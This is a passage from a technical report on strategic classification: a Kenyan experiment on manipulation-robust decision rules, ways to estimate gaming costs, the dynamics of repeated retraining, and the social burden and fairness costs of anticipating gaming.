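| Actual error, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When people knew the rule, the robust rule's error was 51 cents lower than the ordinary rule's, an 11% reduction that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%, while the disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the secret ordinary rule's. An earlier version of the work, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported similar increases of 23% and about 8%. Disclosure raised the robust rule's own error by about 11%.

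Several features of the experiment limit how far these numbers generalise. Phone use predicted the targets only weakly, explaining about 3% of the differences in income between people, so most of the error, even under disclosure, did not come from gaming. For the income target alone, the robust rule's advantage was 19 cents, but with fewer than 100 people in each group it could easily be chance (p = 0.495). The researchers also favoured targets for which the two rules differed substantially, which they say tends to select rules that are more sensitive to gaming, so an average target would probably show a smaller gain.

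The estimated effect of disclosure also depends on who is in the sample. Some people in the complex challenges had already earned money for the same behaviours in a simple challenge, which might have taught them how to respond. When the researchers left them out, the robust rule was still clearly better under disclosure, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the ordinary rule. But the ordinary rule's error was higher under secrecy, at $5.12. That estimate is too imprecise to show that disclosure helps (its standard error is 45 cents). It does, however, make the 23% figure less secure than the comparison between the two disclosed rules.

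### Forecast behaviour and actual behaviour

The experiment's results can also be compared with the model's predictions. Given the estimated costs and the formula β/c, the ordinary income rule should lead a typical person to send 0.395/0.035 = 11 fewer texts, make 0.625/0.48 = 1.3 more calls and receive about 2 more texts. People who saw how the app predicted income sent 17.5 fewer texts on average, made 13.7 more calls and received 6.5 fewer texts. The standard errors are 11.0, 12.9 and 18.8, so these results are compatible with the forecast, but also with no response. For a single target, people's ordinary week-to-week variation was far larger than the changes the model predicted.

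The direction of the response is clearer when the researchers pool all the targets. Under disclosure, 75% of the estimated changes were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 38.5% under secrecy. This suggests that people who didn't know the rule guessed badly.

The model closely predicted the robust rule's error under disclosure ($4.03, against an actual $4.13) but overestimated the ordinary rule's ($7.81, against an actual $4.64). It predicted that disclosure would raise the ordinary rule's error by over $4, but the error rose by 86 cents. The robust rule still had the lower error under disclosure, but by 51 cents rather than the predicted $3.78.

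Much of the forecast damage comes from a few people. On the estimated costs, a typical person who responds to the ordinary income rule gains only about 5 cents:

0.395²/0.035 + 0.065²/0.037 + 0.625²/0.48 = 5.4.

Yet the model predicts that disclosure will raise that rule's root-mean-square error from $3.57 to $3.70. If gaming is unrelated to income, it must introduce a separate root-mean-square error of about 97 cents in payments to cause this increase. That can happen only if some people's gaming ability is many times the average.

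The researchers could not measure such people well. They estimated a person's gaming ability by dividing the observed change in behaviour by the change that the average cost predicts. When a behaviour's estimated cost is in the millions, the predicted change is almost zero, so ordinary week-to-week variation looks like an enormous ability to game. This is probably why the final model multiplies the unexplained part of each person's estimated ability by a factor φ of one millionth.

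The forecast depends heavily on φ. Björkegren and colleagues checked how well the model ranked the rules they had used by error. Assuming that nobody reacts gave a good ranking of the secret rules, but for disclosed rules the rank correlation fell below 50%. The model of gaming did no better with φ near zero. With φ at one in a million, it ranked the disclosed rules almost as well as the assumption of no reaction ranked the secret ones, but with a much larger φ it did worse again. So most of what the model adds to the forecast comes from differences in gaming ability between people, not from the average response that the simple challenges measured directly.

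The simple challenges did not determine φ. The researchers first set it high enough for the two rules to differ noticeably in simulations. They kept that value after watching how well the model fitted behaviour in the complex challenges, except for one week when they tried another. After the experiment, they corrected some mistakes in the cost estimates and chose a new φ that reproduced rules close to those they had used. They acknowledge that watching the results weakens the check for the earlier weeks. They recommend calibrating φ by observing how people behave under any one rule and picking the value that fits best. This needs far less experimentation than deploying every candidate rule, but it still requires deploying one.

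The forecast of the ordinary rule's error was also sensitive to the cost estimates. It was $5.83 with the preliminary costs and $7.81 with the final ones, although the two sets of costs look similar. The final forecast was further from the actual error.

In the appendix, Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by steering the choice away from rules that are prone to gaming, not by predicting the exact amount of gaming. This seems right, and it also means that a large error in the model does no harm if it concerns a rule that the decision-maker should reject anyway. But overestimating gaming could also rule out a good rule. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because it tested only rules that one of the two methods had chosen.

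### Cheaper ways to learn the costs

Few lenders could pay more than a thousand people for months to measure costs. Björkegren and colleagues tried several cheaper ways to estimate these costs, but they tested the resulting rules only in their estimated model of behaviour, not on new people.

The simplest way to measure costs in advance is to ask people. The researchers surveyed 158 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 13 experts in fields such as development economics and machine learning. They asked, for example, how many texts a typical person, who sends 55 a week, would send if each one earned 2 cents. The workers earned a bonus for each answer within 25% of the experimental result. The researchers had intended to survey the Kenyan participants too, but the survey was not ready in time.

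The correlation between survey costs and experimental costs was only 0.30. The survey was especially poor at distinguishing the costs of different behaviours. Among seven behaviours that appeared in the rules for income and intelligence, the most expensive cost about 100 times as much as the cheapest in the experiment, but only about 1.5 times as much in the survey.

The researchers' method of converting answers into costs may be partly responsible. They divided the payment by each respondent's predicted change and averaged the results, counting a prediction of no change as 0.001. A prediction of no change therefore produced a cost 20,000 times as high as a prediction of 20 extra texts. The average mostly reflects how many respondents expected no change, so a median might have been more informative.

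Even so, survey costs were useful for one of the two targets. The table shows the experimental model's predicted error for disclosed rules built in different ways. For two of these rules, LASSO could choose only from the behaviours that were hardest to change.

| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.876 | 4.988 |
| Ordinary, without the cheapest half of behaviours | 3.602 | 4.991 |
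| Ordinary, without the cheapest three quarters | 3.615 | 4.999 |
| Robust, costs from the survey | 3.644 | 4.989 |
| Robust, costs from the experiment | 3.591 | 4.975 |

For income, the survey achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the experimental costs made possible. For intelligence, it achieved none, but there was little to gain. Dropping the cheapest half of the behaviours came within about one cent of the full method for income, and it requires only a ranking of behaviours by cost. That ranking came from the experiment, though, and common sense might have produced a less accurate one. Dropping behaviours also discards information that the robust rule can still use.

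The 2025 paper also suggests building costs up from the market price of a call or a text, which would let a decision-maker predict how gaming changes when prices do. One survey respondent noticed that if calls cost 4 cents a minute and the reward is 2 cents a second, two friends can make a large profit by leaving the line open all day. A quadratic cost fitted to small payments would miss this, because it assumes that each extra second is harder than the one before. In the experiment, the cap on payments limited such schemes.

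A lender usually sees each applicant only once, and may already be using a rule that people are gaming. The appendix extends the method to both situations, but the lender must randomly vary the weight on each behaviour across applicants. The lender can then estimate the costs by comparing people who faced different weights, and subtract the predicted gaming from each person's record to recover their natural behaviour.

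The researchers tested this by keeping only one randomly chosen payment week for each person and repeating the estimate on many such samples. The average of the resulting costs had a correlation of 0.9987 with the full estimates. But a lender would have only one sample, not an average of many, and because the costs range from 0.03 to 184 billion, a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates for the low-cost behaviours are accurate. The estimated effect of technical skill was −0.083 in the full data, but it varied widely across the small samples, averaging 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.98.

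Language models could replace the survey respondents for almost no money. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, their advice raised simulated people's scores even though the models had not seen the decision rule. The Kenyan participants who didn't see the rule did much worse, moving in the rewarded direction less than half the time. The settings may explain the difference, because it is common knowledge that paying off debt helps with a loan application, but few people would guess that sending fewer texts makes them look like a high earner. The simulations compare language models with theoretical rational agents, not with real people, so they can't establish whether a language model would estimate costs better than the survey did. A direct test would be to ask a language model the survey's questions and compare its answers with the costs measured in the experiment.

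### How an estimation error reaches the forecast

Under Jagadeesan and colleagues' bound, discussed earlier, a forecast whose probabilities are off by at most ξ produces a classifier with error at most 2ξ above the best classifier's. When the decision-maker estimates the response model from a sample, ξ depends on how many people they observe.

In the earlier example where half the people never react, the best threshold is 1.0, with an error of 26.1%. Suppose the decision-maker doesn't know what share of people respond and observes 100 people to estimate it. The standard error is 5 percentage points, so with bad luck they might see 60 people respond instead of 50. The forecast is then wrong about 10% of the population, so no predicted probability can be off by more than 0.10. By the bound, the threshold chosen from this forecast has an error at most 20 percentage points above the best.

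A decision-maker who believes that 60% of people respond will set a threshold of 1.25 and forecast an error of 25.2%. The actual error is 26.8%, which is 1.6 points above the forecast but only 0.7 points above the lowest possible error.

A mistake in the noisy-response model, where people aim at slightly wrong thresholds, has a similar effect. Suppose the true σ is 0.2 and the decision-maker estimates 0.25. The two bell curves of people's errors differ by at most 0.107 in the probability they give to any event, so the bound allows a loss of about 21 points. The decision-maker sets a threshold of 0.87 instead of 0.90 and forecasts an error of 23.1%. The actual error is 23.6%, only about 0.01 points higher than at the best threshold. The error changes slowly near the best threshold, so a moderate mistake in the response model adds little to it. The bound is much larger because it also has to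 cover worse cases, in which a small mistake leads to a very different classifier.

Observing more people reduces this kind of error. To be fairly sure that ξ is no more than 0.02 in the first example, the decision-maker has to estimate what share of people respond, with an error of at most 2 percentage points, which takes about 2,500 people. If only one person in seven could affect the comparison between the candidate classifiers, as in the earlier case with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6, the estimate of how many in that group respond could be off by 14 points, so about 50 people would be enough, provided that they all came from that group.

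A larger sample doesn't help if the response model has the wrong form. If everyone aims 0.2 too low, as in one row of the earlier table of response models, a decision-maker who assumes best responses will underestimate the error by 26 points, however precisely they estimate the costs. To detect this, someone has to deploy a rule and compare the forecast with what people do, as the researchers did in Kenya.

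## What repeated retraining does, and when anticipating is better

Many institutions deploy a classifier, collect data on the people who face it, fit a new classifier to those data and repeat, without forecasting how people will respond. Björkegren and colleagues describe this as common practice in industry. Retraining requires no estimate of manipulation costs and no response model, because the new data already reflect how people responded. But they responded to the previous classifier, and the new one will change their behaviour again.

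Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper that shares its title with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later survey, separate two goals that retraining might reach. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of classifier θ on a record z, for example 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and let E stand for the average over a distribution. A performatively stable classifier θ_S satisfies

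θ_S = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_S)} ℓ(z; θ),

and a performatively optimal classifier θ_O satisfies

θ_O = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

In the first formula, the data stay as θ_S has made them, and no other classifier does better on them. In the second, each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce. The strategy-robust classifier of the earlier sections is the optimal one. Retraining repeats the step

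θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ),

so if it settles, it settles on a stable classifier, which may or may not be a good one.

### Fifty rounds from 0.5 to 1.0

The worked example shows how far apart the two can be. Qualified people's scores follow N(1, 0.5), unqualified people's follow N(0, 0.5), and anyone will raise their score by up to 1 to be accepted. Let e(t) be the error from accepting exactly the people who started above t:

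e(t) = ½ Φ((t − 1)/0.5) + ½ [1 − Φ(t/0.5)].

It is lowest at t = 0.5, where it is 15.9%, and it rises equally on both sides.

With a threshold of θ, the classifier accepts everyone who started above θ − 1, so its error is e(θ − 1). The decision-maker then looks for a better threshold on the resulting data. Moving the threshold down into the empty band changes nobody's decision. Moving it to just above θ rejects the spike and accepts only people who started above θ, which gives an error of e(θ).

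| Threshold in use | Its error | Error of a slightly higher threshold on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.75 | 34.9% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 29.7% | 22.8% |
| 1.0 | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 1.25 | 18.8% | 34.9% |
| 1.5 | 15.9% | 42.1% |

Suppose the decision-maker sets thresholds in steps of 0.01 and changes the threshold only when another one has a lower error on the current data. On the data collected at a threshold of 0.5, moving to 0.51 would cut the error from 42.1% to 15.9%. But once the decision-maker adopts 0.51, people move to 0.51 too, and the error is 41.9%. This repeats for fifty rounds, until the threshold reaches 1.0. The people bunched at 1.0 include as many qualified as unqualified ones, so rejecting them no longer lowers the error, and retraining stops with an error of 26.1%.

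A decision-maker who anticipates the response minimises e(θ − 1) instead, which again gives the threshold of 1.5 and its error of 15.9%. Every threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 is stable, but retraining from below stops at 1.0, which has the highest error in that range.

Starting with too high a threshold is no safer. A threshold of 1.6 has an error of 16.3%. In the data collected at that threshold, most people with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 are in fact qualified, and a threshold of 0.5 would have an error of 15.9%. The decision-maker lowers the threshold to reduce the error by less than half a percentage point, but the error jumps to 42.1%, and the threshold then climbs slowly with each retraining. If each round takes a year because loans take a year to repay, the climb takes fifty years.

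### When retraining is sure to settle

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and the population doesn't react too strongly. Their theorem uses three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity from the beginning of the report, which limits how far the data move when the classifier changes.
- L limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the classifier or a record changes.
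- m is the least curvature of the loss as a function of θ. If m is above zero, the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

If the classifier changes by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. This changes the slope of the average loss by at most Lεd, and because the curvature is at least m, the best classifier moves by at most (εL/m)d. Each round of retraining therefore changes the classifier by at most εL/m times as much as the round before. If ε < m/L, this factor is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable classifier. When εL/m is 0.5, seven rounds reduce the distance to that classifier by a factor of more than 100.

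Retraining can fail if any of these conditions does not hold, even when people barely react. In one of the paper's counterexamples, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y equals εθ. If θ starts at 0.3, the outcomes are slightly positive, so retraining sets θ to −1. That makes the outcomes negative, so retraining sets θ to 1. θ keeps alternating between −1 and 1, however small ε is, because the loss is linear in θ and has no curvature to limit the jumps.

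Perdomo and colleagues also show that if the loss changes by at most K per unit of change in a record, every stable classifier lies within 2Kε/m of every optimal one. So retraining is nearly as good as anticipating when people respond weakly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable classifiers can be far from optimal when people respond strongly.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 people from the Give Me Some Credit data. The simulated people could change three of the ten features, and everyone moved by the same amount, −εθ, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. A version that takes one small step per round also settled for small values of ε, although none of the values met the condition that guarantees it, so the condition is stricter than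 necessary, at least for data like these.

The theorem doesn't cover the worked example. The data shift only moderately, with ε below 1, but the loss is the number of mistakes, which changes in jumps and has no curvature. Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that limiting the size of the shift does not guarantee a stable classifier when the loss is the error rate. Lenders often train with a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, which becomes strongly convex with a penalty on large weights. The theorem can then apply, though its guarantee is for the smooth loss rather than the number of wrong decisions.

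### Why a few people who never react upset retraining

When everyone plays a best response, retraining in the example at least stops. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this can fail when some people don't react. They consider a single score, with the chance of being qualified rising with the score, and suppose that a share p of people never change theirs while the rest play best responses. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, no threshold is stable. With repeated retraining, the threshold climbs, falls back to the one that would be best if nobody reacted, and climbs again.

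The people who never react keep their original scores, so they are still in the band below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would classify them better. On the current data, it would also still accept the people who react, because they are all at the old threshold. Every threshold above 0.5 therefore looks too high. At 0.5 or below, the spike of mostly unqualified people makes the threshold look too low.

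If half the people never react, the threshold climbs to 0.90, where the error is 26.2%. Based on the data at that point, returning to 0.5 appears to give an error of 22.8%, but the error after the return is 29.0%, and the threshold starts climbing again. The best fixed threshold, 1.0, has an error of 26.1%, so the error during the cycle is at most three percentage points higher than that.

The relapse is worse when fewer people ignore the classifier. If 10% never react, retraining raises the threshold to 0.98 and then lowers it back to 0.5, because the predicted error there is 25.7%. The actual error is 39.5%, compared with 18.5% at the best threshold, about 1.47.

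These cycles require labels for people the classifier rejected. A lender that learns about repayment only from the people it accepts can compare its current threshold only with higher ones. It has no evidence that 0.5 would be better, because it rejected everyone between 0.5 and the current threshold. In the example, it would raise the threshold as long as the spike contained more unqualified people than qualified ones, and stop at 1.0 whatever the value of p. Its retraining would look stable, but it would not see its mistakes about the people it rejects.

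Imprecise responses can remove the problem. When people respond noisily, the population's aggregate response is smooth, as described earlier, so a locally stable classifier exists even if some people never react. A classifier is locally stable if no small adjustment would improve its performance on the data that results from deploying it.

Suppose people in the example respond this way, with errors of standard deviation 0.2. The best threshold on each new dataset is the score at which qualified and unqualified people are equally common. Starting from 0.5, retraining moves the threshold to 0.73, then to 0.83, and settles near 0.89, which is almost the best possible threshold. Its error rate is 23.6%, so retraining does better here than anticipating responses with the standard model, which is wrong in this case and gives a threshold of 1.5 with an error rate of 29.9%.

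### What the early rounds can cost

Even if retraining ends well, the first few classifiers may perform very badly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a linear rule that sets payments for 10,000 people based on three behaviours. The right payment depends mainly on the first behaviour, which is also the easiest to change. A random half of the people find every behaviour ten times easier to change than the other half do.

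An ordinary regression puts a weight of about 3 on the first behaviour. Its average squared error is 0.25 on the original data but 4,198 after people respond. Under the response rule from the Kenyan experiment, with a cost of 1, people in the less able half add 3 units of the behaviour and earn 9 more than intended. Those in the more able half add 30 units and earn 90 more, which contributes about 90²/2 = 4,050 to the average squared error.

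The table shows the error of each retrained rule after people have responded to it. The decision-maker retrains on either the latest round of data or all the data so far.

| Rule | Latest round only | All rounds so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 4,198 | 4,198 |
| After one retraining | 1,491 | 1,491 |
| After two | 4,215 | 10.1 |
| After three | 1,488 | 8.6 |
| After 1,000 | 8,401 | 7.2 |
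| After 1,001 | 1,101 | 7.2 |

When the decision-maker uses only the latest data, the rule alternates between a high weight on the first behaviour and almost none. People stop inflating the behaviour once it no longer benefits them, which makes it look like a good predictor again. Pooling data across rounds dampens these swings, because the earlier rounds still show what happened when the behaviour carried a large weight. The pooled rule comes close to the strategy-robust rule, whose error is 6.9, but only after the decision-maker has used two very poor rules.

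The simulation is deliberately severe, and it gives the robust method the correct costs. Björkegren and colleagues also simulated retraining with the costs they had estimated in Kenya. Retraining approached the performance of the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for the rule that predicted income, but for the rule that predicted intelligence, retraining eventually did worse than never retraining.

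They expect anticipation to be most useful when mistakes are expensive, the rule can't stay secret, there is little record of past gaming, or updating the rule is slow. A lender with year-long loans meets several of these conditions, while a spam filter that its owner can retrain within hours meets few.

### Learning from responses without knowing the costs

A decision-maker can also search for the optimal classifier by trial, without a model of people's costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a setting where people arrive one at a time. In each round, the decision-maker announces a linear classifier, sees the features the person chooses to show, then learns the true label. It never sees the person's original features or costs, which can differ from person to person and need not follow any distribution.

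They measure success by Stackelberg regret. Let x̂ₜ(θ) be the features that person t would show if they faced classifier θ. The regret after n people is

Σ ℓ(x̂ₜ(θₜ), yₜ; θₜ) − min_θ Σ ℓ(x̂ₜ(θ), yₜ; θ),

the loss the decision-maker incurred minus the loss of the best single classifier, allowing for the different responses people would have made to it. Ordinary regret keeps the recorded features x̂ₜ(θₜ) in both sums. It therefore compares the decision-maker with a classifier that would somehow have met the same data without provoking its own response.

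A decision-maker can have no regret of one kind while the other kind keeps growing. If everyone in the worked example plays a best response, a decision-maker who stays at a threshold of 1.0 has no ordinary regret, because no other threshold does better on the recorded data. But the optimal threshold of 1.5 would have made about ten fewer mistakes per 100 people, so Stackelberg regret keeps growing. If half the people never react, 1.0 is the optimal threshold, and staying there gives no Stackelberg regret. On the recorded data, however, a threshold of 0.5 has an error of 21.0%, compared with 26.1% for 1.0, so ordinary regret grows by about five mistakes per 100 people. An algorithm designed to reduce ordinary regret would therefore move away from the optimal threshold.

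Low ordinary regret is still useful if the goal is stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that algorithms which minimise regret also reach performative stability. This extends the guarantees to common losses, such as the squared loss, that are convex but not strongly convex for each record. The result concerns only whether a process settles, and the example shows that a stable threshold can have a much higher error than the optimal one.

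Dong and colleagues keep Stackelberg regret low with a method that tries a slightly altered classifier each round, observes the loss, and shifts towards alterations that did well. This only works reliably if the loss, including the effect of people's responses, is a convex function of the classifier, so that small improvements lead to the best classifier. They prove that the loss is convex if the cost of a change depends only on the change, is convex, and grows faster than in proportion to the change's size, as a squared distance does.

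The proof also assumes that only people with a bad label change their features, as when spammers rewrite their emails and honest senders don't. With one feature and a cost of ½k(x̂ − x)², a spammer's score under weight θ is θx + θ²/k, which curves upward. The loss from accepting a spammer rises with this score, so it curves upward too. If honest senders responded the same way, the total loss could have several low points, because the loss from rejecting an honest sender falls as the score rises.

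The assumption matters because if only unqualified people gamed the classifier in the worked example, they could close the gap of 1 between the two groups. Every threshold would then have an error of 50%, and the score would be useless.

Learning by trial is also slow. When everyone games the classifier, the upper bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n^¼, where n is the number of people, so reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many people. The bound improves when more people are non-strategic, because the decision-maker can calculate how changing the classifier would have changed the loss on those people's records. Shao and colleagues' results, discussed earlier, suggest that concealing the classifier would make such learning even harder.

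### Who adapts faster

All of these methods assume that people respond fully before the next classifier arrives. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) drops this assumption. In its model, people adapt at their own pace, and the decision-maker chooses whether to update much more slowly or much faster than they do.

If the decision-maker updates slowly, people have time to settle on their best response to each classifier. The decision-maker is then the leader, as in the standard model, and can reach the performatively optimal classifier. If it retrains much faster than people adapt, it responds to each change they make before they make the next one. People who understand this become the leaders, choosing their features based on the classifier that will result. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who sometimes log off together, wait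 for the pricing algorithm to react to the shortage, and come back when fares have risen.

Both sides can prefer this reversal. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is y = x plus noise, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. People can raise their feature by up to 2, and the decision-maker predicts y as θx. If the decision-maker leads, it expects a shift of 2 and chooses θ = 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2, so people gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If people lead and shift by s, retraining responds with θ = 1/(1 + s²), so they gain s/(1 + s²). This is largest at s = 1, where it is 0.5, because a larger shift lowers θ enough to reduce their gain. The decision-maker's avoidable loss, measured as half the squared error, also falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

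The formula in this example has no constant term. Everyone moves by the same amount, so a constant term would let the decision-maker subtract the shift, and the shift would not increase its loss whichever side moved first. Zrnic and colleagues' result for logistic regression doesn't have this weakness because only people with the bad label shift their features in that setting. Neither side does worse there when people lead, whatever the base distribution. In simulations, the advantage disappeared when people could change their features only slightly or when 90% of them had the good label.

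In both examples, people also choose their shift as a group. A single loan applicant who holds back has almost no effect on the next classifier and gives up the benefit, so applicants would need to coordinate as the drivers did. If they don't, a lender that retrains quickly should expect them to respond to the rule in force when they apply.

### Fitting a response model to earlier deployments

A decision-maker can use data from past classifiers to estimate how people respond, then use that estimate to choose the next classifier. This is a middle course between forecasting everything in advance and retraining without modeling the response. Zrnic and colleagues note that estimating people's best response first can be more efficient than learning by trial alone. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic find that algorithms that use known structure in the shift need fewer samples than generic trial-and-error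 methods.

In the worked example, one deployment is enough to choose the new threshold if the decision-maker's model of how people respond is right. Before the classifier, 42% of people scored between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the decision-maker deploys a threshold of 0.5. If nobody is left in that band, it can conclude that everybody responds and will move by up to 1, and it can go straight to a threshold of 1.5 instead of raising it over fifty rounds of retraining. If 21% of people are still in the band, it can conclude that half of people never respond, and go straight to 1.0.

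A wrong model may do little harm if it fits the observed response. Suppose people follow noisy response with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the decision-maker assumes that each person either never reacts or plays a best response. About 25% of people remain in the band, so the decision-maker estimates that 60% never react, chooses a threshold of 0.75, and forecasts an error of 25.2%. The actual error is 24.0%, only 0.4 percentage points above the best possible.

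But the data from one classifier describe only the people who were near its threshold. Suppose that people who start below 0.5 will move by up to 1, while people who start above 0.5 will move by at most 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 reveals only how far the first group will move, and a decision-maker who assumes everyone will move that far will choose a threshold of 1.5 and forecast an error of 15.9%. Of the people who start between 0.5 and 1.5, however, only those above 1.0 can reach the new threshold, so the actual error is 26.1%. As in the result by Lin and Zrnic mentioned earlier, more data of the same kind can't remove this mistake. Deploying the threshold of 1.5 would reveal it, though, because the people who started between 0.5 and 1.0 would still be there, where the decision-maker expected no one.

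Retraining can also correct a forecast that was roughly right. In the 2020 version of their simulation, Björkegren and colleagues gave the robust method costs twice as high as the true ones and ignored the links between behaviours. The resulting rule had an error of 10.8, compared with 1.9 for a rule built on the true costs and 3,961 for ordinary regression. They then retrained it on people's actual responses, pooling the data from each round. The error fell to 4.4 after one retraining and 2.5 after two. When they started from ordinary regression instead, the error was 626 after one retraining and still 2.1 after 100 rounds.

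## Who pays when the classifier anticipates gaming

The previous sections ranked thresholds by their error. In the worked example, where anyone will raise their score by up to 1 point to be accepted, the best threshold is 1.5. But thresholds also differ in what they cost applicants. Milli and colleagues measure this by the social burden, which is the average cost that truly qualified people must pay to be accepted:

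burden(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ].

The minimum is the lowest cost of changing to features that the classifier accepts, and it is zero for anyone already accepted. The average covers only qualified people, those with y = 1.

In the example, a person who starts at x and faces a threshold of θ has to pay θ − x, or nothing if x is above θ. The scores of qualified people follow N(1, 0.5), so

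burden(θ) = (θ − 1) Φ((θ − 1)/0.5) + 0.5 φ((θ − 1)/0.5),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At θ = 1 the left-hand term is zero, and the burden is 0.5 × 0.399 = 0.20.

| Threshold | Error after people respond | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 34.9% | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 26.1% | 0.20 |
| 1.25 | 18.8% | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 15.9% | 0.54 |

The last step, from 1.25 to 1.5, reduces error the least for the burden it adds. It removes about 3 percentage points of error and adds 0.19 to the burden, while going from 0.5 to 1.0 removes 16 points and adds 0.16.

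Raising the threshold to 1.5 restores the decision-maker's original accuracy, but the 68.3% of qualified people who start between 0.5 and 1.5 must then change their features to be accepted. This costs them 0.50 on average, half of what acceptance is worth to them. If nobody could game the classifier, the threshold would be 0.5 and they would be accepted at no cost.

The measure includes costs that nobody would incur. At a threshold of 1.5, a qualified person who starts at 0.2 adds 1.3 to the sum, though they would give up and lose only the 1 that acceptance is worth. Capping each person's cost at 1 lowers the burden from 0.54 to 0.50. Milli and colleagues considered a measure of this kind, based on people's actual gains, but it is meaningful only if people respond optimally, which the researchers doubt. They leave out unqualified people because it is unclear whether making a loan easier to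 get helps someone who will default on it.

### When accuracy and burden must rise together

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general if a change has a cost only when it makes a good outcome more likely, and the cost rises with the improvement. Every classifier then has the same effect as a cut-off on the probability of a good outcome. Without gaming, the best cut-off is 0.5. With gaming, accuracy rises until the cut-off reaches some higher value τ*, then falls. Raising the cut-off never lowers the burden. Any classifier more accurate than the 0.5 cut-off under gaming therefore also has a higher burden.

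The strategy-robust classifier uses τ*, the most burdensome cut-off a decision-maker could have reason to choose. Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice will often lie between 0.5 and τ*. One of their examples is an aid organisation using a classifier after a natural disaster. People in need may find it very hard to change their features, so a strict rule would hurt them, but a lenient one would let others use up scarce aid. They also show that performatively stable classifiers are never stricter than τ*. In the worked example, retraining from below stops at a threshold of 1.0, where the error is higher than at 1.5 but the burden is well under half as large.

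The theorem depends on its cost function, which lets people swap any features for equally promising ones at no cost. Suppose instead that the cost of a change is the straight-line distance, and that the decision-maker in the worked example also sees a second score, independent of the first and equally informative. The best linear classifier now adds the two scores. After people respond, its error is 7.9% and its burden is 0.38, compared with 15.9% and 0.54 for the best classifier that uses one score. Both fall because the added information puts qualified people further from the boundary. With a fixed set of features, a stricter threshold still increases the burden on applicants, but adding a feature can sometimes improve accuracy without increasing that burden.

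### Credit scores and the gap between groups

The burden can fall more heavily on one group even if everyone faces the same costs. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful ones who are not native speakers. Qualified non-native speakers therefore score lower than equally qualified native speakers and have to raise their scores more to reach the same threshold. A group whose qualified members score lower bears a higher burden than the other group, and under mild conditions on the costs the gap grows as the threshold rises.

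The researchers illustrated this with the 301,536 credit scores discussed earlier, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lenders typically required 58 for a prime-rate loan. A person counted as creditworthy unless they had fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Creditworthy Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than creditworthy white borrowers. The researchers assumed that each extra point costs α and computed the burden of every threshold from 0 to 100. The gap in burden between the groups grew with the threshold for every α they tried. It grew faster when they assumed that a point costs Black borrowers more, as the wage gap might suggest.

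The experiment measured the difference in scores, but not the costs. Under a linear cost, doubling α doubles the gap at every threshold, so the size of the gap depends on a number the researchers chose. The scores are also ranks in the population, and there is no reason to think moving up one rank takes the same effort everywhere on the scale.

### Equally qualified, with unequal costs

Suppose two groups have identical scores and qualifications, but raising a score by a point costs 1 in one group and 2 in the other. If the groups are equally large and the decision-maker must use a single threshold, the best threshold in the worked example is 1.25.

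| At a threshold of 1.25 | Low-cost group | High-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted if they started above | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Qualified people rejected | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Unqualified people accepted | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Error | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Social burden | 0.35 | 0.70 |

An audit that compared only error rates would find no difference between the groups. But most mistakes in the low-cost group are undeserved acceptances, and most in the high-cost group are undeserved rejections.

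Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern is unavoidable in a model where a person's features determine whether they are qualified. One threshold would classify the advantaged group perfectly, and a lower one would do so for the disadvantaged group. A sensible decision-maker chooses one of these thresholds or something between them, so every mistake either admits an unqualified member of the advantaged group or rejects a qualified member of the disadvantaged group. The cost need not be money. Hu and colleagues show that their condition also covers groups that pay the same price, because the same sum means more to a poorer family.

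Separate thresholds would remove the difference in decisions, but the law often forbids them. In the example, thresholds of 1.5 for the low-cost group and 1.0 for the high-cost group would each reject 15.9% of qualified people, but the burdens would still differ, at 0.54 and 0.40. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) notes that, in general, accepting qualified people at equal rates does not guarantee a small gap in burden.

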